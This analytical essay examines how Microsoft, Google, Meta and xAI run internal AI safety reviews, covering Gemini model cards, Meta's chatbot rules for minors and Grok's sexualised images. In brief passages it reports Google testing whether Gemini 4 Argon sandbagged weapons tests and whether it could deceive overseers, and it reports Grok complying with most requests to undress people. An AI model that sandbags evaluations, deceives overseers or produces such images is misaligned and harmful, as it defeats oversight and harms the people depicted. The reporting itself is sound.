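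Microsoft's case studies show testing that changed products. Before it offered the image generator MAI-Image-2 to Azure customers, the team ran centralized evaluations and then added filters, including stricter ones for pictures of children. Microsoft had made a similar adjustment to an earlier version and kept it even though it also blocked some harmless images, accepting a small loss of product quality.

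Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and manage calendars, went through a Sensitive Uses review because it acts on a user's behalf. Central staff helped identify the risks, and the product team made the assistant ask permission before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and to everyone else in June. Microsoft doesn't say whether the team had wanted to launch sooner, so reviewers may have imposed the three-month gap between releases, or the team may have planned it.

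Another fix was less secure. When testers gave voice recordings to Phi-4, one of Microsoft's small models, its responses included guesses about sensitive traits, such as the speaker's personality or country of origin, in 27% of tests. Adding a written instruction not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4%. But Microsoft lets people download its Phi models, and anyone who runs a copy can leave the instruction out.

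Microsoft chose these examples, and all of them ended in a release. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft has also said that it declined to build and deploy some applications after Sensitive Uses reviews, but it did not say how many. The program has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and the claim would be true even if only a handful had ended in refusal.

### Can anyone calculate a compliance rate?

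To find out how often product groups follow the rule, an outsider would need to calculate

compliance rate = launches that completed the required review ÷ launches that required one

Microsoft provides something close to the number of launches reviewed, but even that is uncertain because it describes the same figure of nearly 2,500 as cases that teams submitted for guidance, reviews it conducted and releases it assessed. It does not report how many launches needed a review. Compliance was almost perfect if 2,500 did, but if the number was 3,000, about one launch in six went ahead without a review. The Indian test would not have shown up in these figures, since a team that never asks for a review adds nothing to the count.

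Outsiders also can't work out how often reviewers intervene, because Microsoft doesn't say how many of its reviews ended in a change, a delay or a refusal. The July 2023 promise on independent testing is equally hard to check. Microsoft's central red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, but the company doesn't say how many high-risk systems it released that year.

Reports from outsiders give some indication of what reviewers miss. Microsoft's security response center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. These cases would be a useful check on the quality of Microsoft's reviews if the company disclosed how many involved products that had passed a review.

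Microsoft probably has much of the missing data. In September 2024 it gave its internal teams a dashboard that tracks which parts of the company use its review software and whether they complete the requirements, according to its 2025 report. Such a dashboard can miss a team that never opened a case, but Microsoft also keeps inventories of its AI models and services. Its auditors could compare those inventories with the review records and publish the number of launches that had no review.

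## Has Google kept one safety standard through its reorganizations?

Google has moved the people who check its AI systems at least five times since 2021. Outsiders can't calculate how often Microsoft's reviewers get their way, and at Google it is hard even to track who the reviewers are and whom they work for. Over the same years, Google replaced a review that most teams could skip with RAISE, its compulsory launch process, so its rule now covers more products even though the reviewers' managers keep changing.

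### When the review was optional

Google set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to judge projects against its new AI principles, which ruled out weapons. The company had adopted the principles in response to employee protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's algorithms to analyze drone footage. According to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024), the team stopped the release of image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes. It also prompted Google to restrict how its Bard chatbot used personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it as a human.

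This review was optional for most teams, although every project had to pass a privacy review. A team of about 30 people carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. The team had some authority to stop the projects it reviewed, but managers in a hurry could often avoid review by not submitting their projects.

Google Research, a separate unit, had its own specialists in responsible AI. In February 2021, after a dispute over the departure of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, Google put them under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilize the groups. The specialists still had to persuade product teams to work with them. One insider told Tech Brew (2022) that if the specialists couldn't show that ethics made a product better, "it's not like they stop making the product".

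### Into the lab and out again

In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into the compliance office of global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Google said this would centralize oversight of all its products. Some team members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users.

The next year, Google combined its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that Responsible AI remained part of Google Research's work. Many of the specialists were therefore in a different unit from the people building the most capable models. By December, a council inside Google DeepMind, rather than Responsible Innovation, was conducting the ethical reviews of Gemini, the lab's most advanced models. Other staff reviewed products elsewhere in the company.

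In January 2024 Jen Gennai, who had founded Responsible Innovation, left her post, and Google split up the team. About nine in ten members went to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and also belonged to global affairs. Some employees told WIRED that nobody had explained how reviews would now work. A Google spokesman declined to explain it but said the change would strengthen the work because trust and safety was already part of the company's product reviews. He had a point, since reviewers in the launch process see products whose managers would never have asked for advice.

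That April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the specialists in Google Research to Google DeepMind. He told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the move would bring the specialists closer to where Google builds its models, and that Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features. This standardization may have been an early step toward RAISE.

The team behind the Gemini chatbot also moved to DeepMind in October. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, expected the move to improve feedback and allow "fast deployment" of new models. It almost eliminated the usual separation between the lab that makes a promise and the division that launches the product, at least for Gemini, because both now reported to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Search, YouTube and Google Cloud remained outside the lab.

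Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day in August 2026 to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over the models, the research and the chatbot, and reports to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which doesn't mention the safety teams.

Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that three of the lab's engineers thought Google was moving power from London to its California headquarters. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

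The new management was under pressure to launch. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays on Google's neglect of coding, not on safety reviews, so the delays are not evidence that anyone was using their authority to stop a launch.

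Later in August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. The team tests whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team may include people whom Google had put in DeepMind two years earlier to be near the models.

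Members of the team feared that they would lose independence and see less of the Gemini developers' work, so they would no longer know which research questions to ask. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in the lab, but Google turned them down, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programs and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products.

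### Close to the developers or independent of them?

Google wanted its specialists to be close to the models in 2024 and close to one another in 2026. Both aims are sensible, but they are in tension.

Safety staff who work beside the developers hear about a new ability while the model is still in training. They can test unfinished versions and ask an engineer why a result looks odd. But they share a boss with the developers, and that boss wants to launch the model and decides whether they get promoted. Staff in another division can object with less risk to their careers, but they usually learn about problems later, if at all.

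A rough way to compare the two arrangements is to multiply the share of serious problems that staff notice by the share of those they push hard enough to get fixed. The percentages in this table are invented.

| | Problems noticed | Share of those pushed until fixed | All problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lab, under the lab's boss | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| In another division | 40% | 80% | 32% |
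| In the lab, under a separate boss | 80% | 80% | 64% |

With these numbers, moving the team out of the lab has no net benefit, because the staff's loss of knowledge cancels out their added freedom. The staff could lose even more knowledge in practice if developers share less with reviewers whose interests differ from theirs, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The third row resembles BP's arrangement after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Google could get the same result if the 90 people kept working alongside the Gemini developers, with full access to unfinished models, and only their reporting line changed. In that case the transfer might even be an improvement.

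Global affairs has its own conflict of interest, however. It doesn't depend on launch dates as the lab does, but it lobbies lawmakers. If Google's researchers found that long conversations with a chatbot made lonely people worse off, lawmakers who wanted to regulate chatbots would cite the finding, so global affairs would have a reason to discourage the study or keep it private. There is no public evidence that this has happened at Google.

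The earlier transfer is a partial test. Responsible Innovation's members had the same fear when they joined global affairs in 2022, and the team still completed its 500 reviews the following year, including Bard's. But the number of reviews doesn't show whether the reviewers had become more lenient. Still, global affairs also contained Google's compliance staff, at least in 2024, and they would have good reason to want thorough tests now that California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

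The staff's refusals to transfer are some of the better evidence that their worries were sincere, and they know the work better than any outsider. But they may also have had other reasons to stay, since a job at a famous research lab is usually better for a scientist's career than one in a policy department.

### The "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and anyone could use it for free. It was arguably the most capable AI model any company had released, but Google published nothing about its safety tests at the time. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline of what followed. PauseAI wants Google held accountable, but news reports from the time agree with most of the dates.

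On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the lab had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental". On April 9 the card had still not appeared, and Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked whether the British or American government had tested the model.

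Google published a six-page card on April 16, the day it made essentially the same model available as a "preview". The card did not mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users could get the model.

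Bankston's second explanation fits what Google wrote. The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became "generally available". Under such a policy, Google controls when the public learns about a model's risks, because it chooses how to label the release. A company could put off the full report for months by leaving a popular model in preview.

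On April 28 Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It named one of them, the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

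Google's statement did not include the date the institute got access. If that was after March 25, the government's results could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

This was relabeling, at least for reporting purposes, because a model that anyone can use for free has been launched, whatever the company calls it. Google said it had tested the model internally beforehand, and nobody has shown otherwise, so the label seems to have delayed the publication of results but not the testing.

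The relabeling was also surprising because the people who built the model, the chatbot team and many of the responsible AI specialists all worked in Google DeepMind by then. The card was late even though the safety staff were close by and no distant division was escaping the lab's supervision. Competition is a likelier cause, since OpenAI, which has no comparable set of divisions, had also published the card for its Deep Research model weeks late that year.

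### Which promises were at issue?

The letter concerned the Seoul commitments. In the first, companies agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it assessed the model first. Publishing the results late does not break a promise to run tests, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide when it needs outside evaluators. Even PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the spirit of this commitment.

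The eighth commitment, under which companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks, is a bigger problem for Google. Google could have met it with a single sentence, even one saying that no government was involved. Instead it gave reporters no answer in April, mentioned unnamed testers later that month, and named the British institute only in August, five months after the release.

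The Seoul text lets companies withhold some dangerous or commercially sensitive information, but the name of a government tester seems neither dangerous nor commercially sensitive.

Google's 2023 promise to the White House was more specific about publication. It required reports on major models to include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities where Google could responsibly disclose them. Nolan and Kahn thought the promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six-page card lacked key results from these tests, so Google probably did not keep the promise properly until June at the earliest.

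Google can fairly reply that the promises quoted against it contain no deadlines. The lawmakers seem to have recognized this weakness, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name every outside tester along with the dates of the tests.

The results Google eventually published were reassuring in some areas. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google concluded that the model had not reached its thresholds for acting autonomously or for reasoning that could help it deceive its overseers. These findings make the delay less harmful in hindsight, but nobody outside Google could have known them in March.

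### What changed with Gemini 4 Argon

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3, by publishing the safety results at the same time as the model. However, a review on thezvi's blog complained that the outside testers were still anonymous.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to a selected group of cybersecurity defenders on September 30, 2026, as reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). These users belonged to Google's Fairwind Program and could use the model without its usual guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains Google's safety work and came out on October 13, the same month as the full safety report.

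| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| First users | Anyone, free of charge | Vetted cybersecurity defenders |
| First safety document | 22 days later | About two weeks later |
| Length | Six pages | More than 90 pages |
| Outside testing | Not mentioned at first, then unnamed testers | Sections on outside tests for weapons, hacking and manipulation |

The additional pages cover important questions, though they do not prove that the tests were better. Google examined whether Argon recognized that it was being tested for weapons knowledge and deliberately did badly. It also measured how well the model's safeguards withstood attempts to get around them, and assessed whether AI was speeding up its own research. It found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it.

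Google again released the model to users before it published the report. This time, though, the label matched the release, because Google had chosen the users. Google's framework makes an exception for trusted testers. A security team that uses the model for its daily work doesn't quite fit that description, but it comes much closer than the general public did in 2025.

It is too early to credit or blame the transfer to global affairs. Argon launched within weeks of it, so Google's staff probably did much of the testing under the old arrangement. The California law may also explain the fuller report. The next major Gemini model will be a better test of whether the responsibility team still gets early access and whether its findings appear on time.

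### DeepMind's promise about military use

Google acquired DeepMind in 2014. Time magazine reported in 2024 that the lab's founders had obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. That promise was stricter than the company-wide principles Google adopted in 2018, which ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms but allowed other military work. Google therefore had two standards on military use for several years.

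DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, and their ideas included nonprofit status for the lab. Google ended the talks in 2021 and rejected the request. A separate legal structure might have allowed the lab to refuse a customer, depending on its terms. Without one, DeepMind had to rely on Google to keep the promise.

In the same year, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google sold the service through its cloud business, which had never been part of DeepMind. DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023 made it hard to tell which technology the old terms covered, because the combined lab developed Gemini and Google Cloud sold it to customers. DeepMind's promise had a coverage gap, because its researchers could refuse to do any military work themselves and another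 division could still sell their model to an army.

In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to Time. A month earlier, in the memo announcing the responsible AI specialists' move, Pichai had told employees that work was not the place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

In February 2025 Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The decision angered many engineers, and Nolan traces the later union drive to it. Headquarters changed the rule openly and for everyone, so the change was not a bypass.

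Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 that lets the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior researchers at Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The contract contains some restrictions, which Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called "meaningless weasel words".

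Alex Turner, who had worked on the lab's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June over the agreement. He had spent months trying to change the company's position and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. If a safety researcher with such access to senior people could not change the decision, the lab's staff probably had little authority over how customers used their models.

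A group of employees in London began a union drive in May to regain some influence. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. Google says it will negotiate in good faith, but the two sides have already disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

Google's size and structure can't fully explain its agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI signed a similar one, as did Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Companies were therefore under considerable pressure to give way, and one with a large cloud business to protect may have felt it more than most.

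Google's rules on military work are more consistent now than in 2021, because DeepMind no longer has a stricter standard than the division that sells its models. Google did this by dropping its company-wide ban on weapons and selling DeepMind's models to the military. DeepMind's founders had tried to rule out such sales when Google bought the lab.

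## What happens when the chief executive overrules safety staff?

Google's headquarters openly dropped its rule against weapons. A chief executive can also override safety staff, leaving a rule in place but setting aside the advice of the people who look after it. A stronger headquarters, with a central safety team that reports to the top, is the obvious remedy for a bypass like Microsoft's test in India. Meta and xAI are a test of that remedy, because each has a founder who can settle any dispute between divisions. At both companies, staff warned about sexual content involving minors, and the company went ahead. The evidence that the chief executive personally made that choice is stronger for Meta than for xAI, but second-hand for both.

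### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could say, and one line allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the Reuters story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

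Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were errors that contradicted company policy and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them but declined to share the revised document.

The reviewers approved the standards, so on its face this was not an override. The standards also forbade chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had apparently thought about where romantic talk with children should stop. That makes an oversight less likely, although a tired reviewer could easily miss a bad line in a document that long.

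In 2023, Senator Edward Markey asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. In September 2025, he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg again to ask how the company had produced and approved the standards, and whether chatbot testers had used them (Markey, 2025).

### The messages in the New Mexico case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. A week before the trial, in January 2026, the state made some of Meta's internal messages public in a court filing. Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Aaj News ran a longer version as *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits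 for minors, court says* (2026), but the headline wrongly attributes the state's claim to the court.

The main messages date from early 2024, when Meta released the companions. In January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that a product letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it.

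In February an employee relayed that Zuckerberg also wanted to block adults from using such characters for romance, and to prevent at least younger teenagers from having explicit conversations. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasize choice and non-censorship. In March an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing "Mark's decision". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach unwise, and worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

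Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages cited in the filing. The remark about parental controls is at least two steps removed from him, since an employee was repeating what the leaders of a rival group had said. Those leaders may have reported his decision accurately. But a product group that can cite the chief executive doesn't have to win the argument with safety staff, who may have no way to check what he said.

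Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage characters for romance. More than a year later, in April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found sexualized underage characters among Meta's chatbots, and sexual role-play open to users of all ages. If Stone is right, either the product teams ignored limits that Zuckerberg wanted, or he did not insist on them.

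The March messages also mention work on romance chatbots for users under 18. The line in the content standards that allowed romantic conversations with children is more consistent with that work than with Meta's explanation that the line was an error, though no published document connects the line to the chatbot work.

Days before the filing became public, Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version. This went further than the parental controls its staff had wanted nearly two years earlier. By the time of the suspension, Meta had faced two news investigations and a backlash in Congress, and the trial was about to start.

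### What the court decided

The trial was mainly about social media. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance that harmed teenagers' mental health and exposed children to sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total at $942 million.

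*Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (PBS News, 2026) describes a much larger award in a separate case. Hendricks (2026) reported in *No corporation is too powerful* that a jury in that case found Meta had misled Facebook users about their data, misinformation and hate speech, and that another judge then set the amount.

Only a few of the 201 numbered paragraphs in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) discuss chatbots. Judge Biedscheid remarked that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, and had then "expressed exasperated surprise" that they misused its chatbots. The table separates the state's claims from what the documents and the court support.

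| | State's allegation | Documents in the January filing | Court's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's role | He drove Meta to reject its safety staff's advice | Colleagues' accounts of his views, nothing he wrote | None |
| Parental controls | Meta declined to impose reasonable safeguards | Employees discuss his refusal | None |
| Sexualized chats involving minors | Meta failed to prevent them | Safety staff objected to underage romantic characters, and he reportedly agreed | Users misuse chatbots in this way, and Meta should have expected it |
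| Instagram and Facebook | Meta misled young users and created a nuisance | Mostly outside the chatbot messages | Upheld by the jury and the judge |

Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots. The order also bars adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors. But it may not cover Meta's chatbots on WhatsApp, which Biedscheid exempted from his measures because it does not recommend strangers to children.

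Supervision of Meta is fairly light, although the state describes the outcome as five years of supervised reform. Meta must file a public report on its own compliance twice a year. The state asked for an independent monitor, but Biedscheid refused because the standards the monitor would apply were too vague. If Meta breaks the order, the state has to notice and go back to court. The measures protect only children in New Mexico (PBS News, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026).

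Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. It is unclear whether Meta has since filed the appeal. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so some of the changes could be delayed for a long time.

Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that some of the order's terms match changes Meta had already made. The judge took others from Meta's own proposals. Still, the order restricts Zuckerberg in a way that no safety team at Meta could. Before the judgment, he could have withdrawn the company's protections for teenagers whenever he liked. Now Meta may not weaken them during the five years without the state's written agreement or the court's permission.

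### Grok on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X realized they could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. xAI owned X and had just built Grok's image-editing tools into the network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of 4.6 million images. Its figure for children is therefore based on roughly 100 images. Sampling error alone means the true number could be about a fifth higher or lower, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty, but any figure in that range is very large.

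The best account of what happened inside the company is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. Two people told the reporters that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The danger was also public by June 2025, when users complained that Grok was undressing real women and one post about it drew more than 27 million views.

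Some of xAI's problems were ones that a stronger headquarters is supposed to solve. X's safety staff struggled to find out which xAI team to contact, although the two businesses had the same owner. X's filters normally caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which does not work on images Grok has just made. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team, which worked on dangers such as cyberweapons, had two or three people. In early December, three senior employees from the small group that oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving.

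Musk had been a constant presence at xAI's offices since leaving his government post in May 2025, and two people said he championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, headquarters has to be careful about rewarding divisions for what is easy to count, but at xAI the pressure to chase such a number came from the chief executive.

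Musk's decisions about the image tools are harder to establish. In January he celebrated Grok's rise in the app store rankings and said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that it had made. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that he first reacted to the altered pictures by laughing. A single source told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that he had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays a former employee's claim that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Ashley St. Clair, whom users targeted with Grok's images, said on the record that he often messaged xAI's engineers about how Grok should behave, but she was in a custody dispute with him at the time.

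None of these reports describes a message showing that Musk received and rejected the warnings from X's safety teams. He and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions. The case may not count as an override, because xAI had so few safety staff to give advice. A chief executive who keeps the safety team that small will seldom need to overrule it, but whether Musk kept it small on purpose is unknown.

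xAI had a commercial reason to move slowly, since daily downloads of Grok between January 1 and 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December. It limited image generation to paying users. On January 14, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes, but the Post found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI also advertised new safety jobs.

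Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked standard protections, including adequate testing before release, and that the companies misled the public about its safeguards. It notes that xAI and X reported 220,234 cases of suspected child exploitation in January, up from 116,850 in December. The increase could reflect more abuse or better detection, so it doesn't by itself show that abuse rose.

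A spokesperson for the AI unit replied that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. The company said it had promptly tightened the safeguards, and that it now screens every request and checks every image. But an estimate from one worker on the image generator casts doubt on the claim that users had to work hard. The worker told the Post that Grok had complied with about 90% of the requests to undress someone that the worker saw from the spring of 2025.

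### Did the merger change who answers for safety?

In February 2026, after the worst of the scandal, SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said around then that they were leaving xAI. Former employees blamed the company's disregard for safety, while Musk suggested that the departures were part of a reorganization.

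Since the merger, a scandal over Grok could also hurt the AI business's parent, a rocket company that depends on government customers. The company's tone has become more serious, and in November it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". The lawsuits would explain this change of tone just as well as the merger.

Musk ran xAI before the merger and now runs SpaceX, so safety staff who appeal over an xAI manager's head still end up with him. It is not publicly clear who has led the AI unit's safety work since the merger, and xAI's framework does not name anyone who approves a launch. Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies from the AI unit, so it did not have to work out which of them was responsible.

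### What a founder's votes do to the board

A board of directors can normally order a chief executive to keep the company's promises, and dismiss him if he refuses. But shareholders elect the directors, so a founding chief executive who holds most of the votes can replace directors who oppose him, and the directors know this. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board then has formal authority over him but very little real authority.

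Founders often keep control through shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company, each of his shares has k votes, and everyone else's shares have one. His portion of the votes is

v = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If the chief executive's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, he has a majority of the votes once he owns more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9%. With 10%, he has 53% of the votes.

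Such a founder has less reason than a division manager to gamble with the company's money, because he takes the same share of gains and losses. In the earlier example, an early launch cost the firm $20 million on average, so a founder with a 10% stake would lose $2 million. But he may have other reasons to launch, such as beating a rival or a dislike of anything he considers censorship. If those reasons are worth more than $2 million to him, he will launch early, and the other shareholders will lose $18 million on average.

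Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta and chairs its board. Meta's framework on catastrophic risks makes the board responsible for overseeing compliance, so if he violated the framework, directors he can replace would have to stop him. Musk has also long had voting control of SpaceX.

Founder control can also help safety. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that had probably strained to meet profit forecasts, and a founder with a majority of votes can miss a forecast and keep his job. He could delay a model for a year while investors complained. BP, General Motors and Boeing had no controlling founder, and their boards did not prevent their disasters. But founder control makes a company's safety promises depend heavily on what one person believes, which can be hard to predict from his public statements. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports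 that in April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the people building advanced AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. A founder can also sincerely fear that AI will kill everyone and still take little interest in the harms his staff warn him about.

### What safety staff can still do

A safety team that reports to the chief executive can't stop him from overruling it, but it can make a casual override harder, for example by insisting on hearing the decision from him. Meta's staff heard about "Mark's decision" from the group that opposed them. If an override counted only once the chief executive had signed a page stating the advice he was rejecting, product leaders could not invoke his authority on their own, and he would at least have read the objection.

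Narrow requests may also succeed more often than broad ones. According to the employees, Zuckerberg agreed to block romantic characters under 18 but refused parental controls, which would have let parents switch the whole product off. That is only one case, and the limit he accepted does not seem to have held.

Written objections can matter later if they come out in a lawsuit. The public saw the Meta emails only because the state obtained them for its case, too late to help teenagers who used the companions in 2024. A chief executive who expects a court to read such emails might take the objections more seriously, or might tell staff to stop putting them in writing.

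Resigning is less effective than it seems. The three senior people who announced their departures from xAI in early December may have had good reasons, but with them gone, there were fewer people inside the company to object when the image tools spread on X that month.

Safety staff could also take the dispute past the chief executive to independent directors. That can work in an ordinary company, where the directors can dismiss him. If he is a founder with the power to remove them, they can still commission an investigation or resign in public, but they cannot force him to reverse his decision. Binding him requires an obligation that someone outside the company can enforce, which regulators tried to create for privacy with their 2019 order against Facebook.

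## Do diversified companies keep AI promises less well than specialized labs?

The AI companies whose failures have been described so far all have more than one business. Specialized labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic may fail just as often, so this does not show that having several businesses caused the failures. Two scorecards grade both kinds of company by the same criteria, and interviews and surveys of people who work on AI give some idea of what happens inside the companies.

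### How the companies scored on the White House commitments

To grade the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One indicator is whether outsiders red-team the company's models. A company got a point if its own published documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The team ignored anything published after 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

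OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were all large American developers of advanced models.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% |

The two specialized labs average 82% and the four diversified companies 71%, a gap of about three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied two of those indicators. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models and had red-teamed for every type of risk on the White House list. Without these two indicators, the averages are 80% and 76%.

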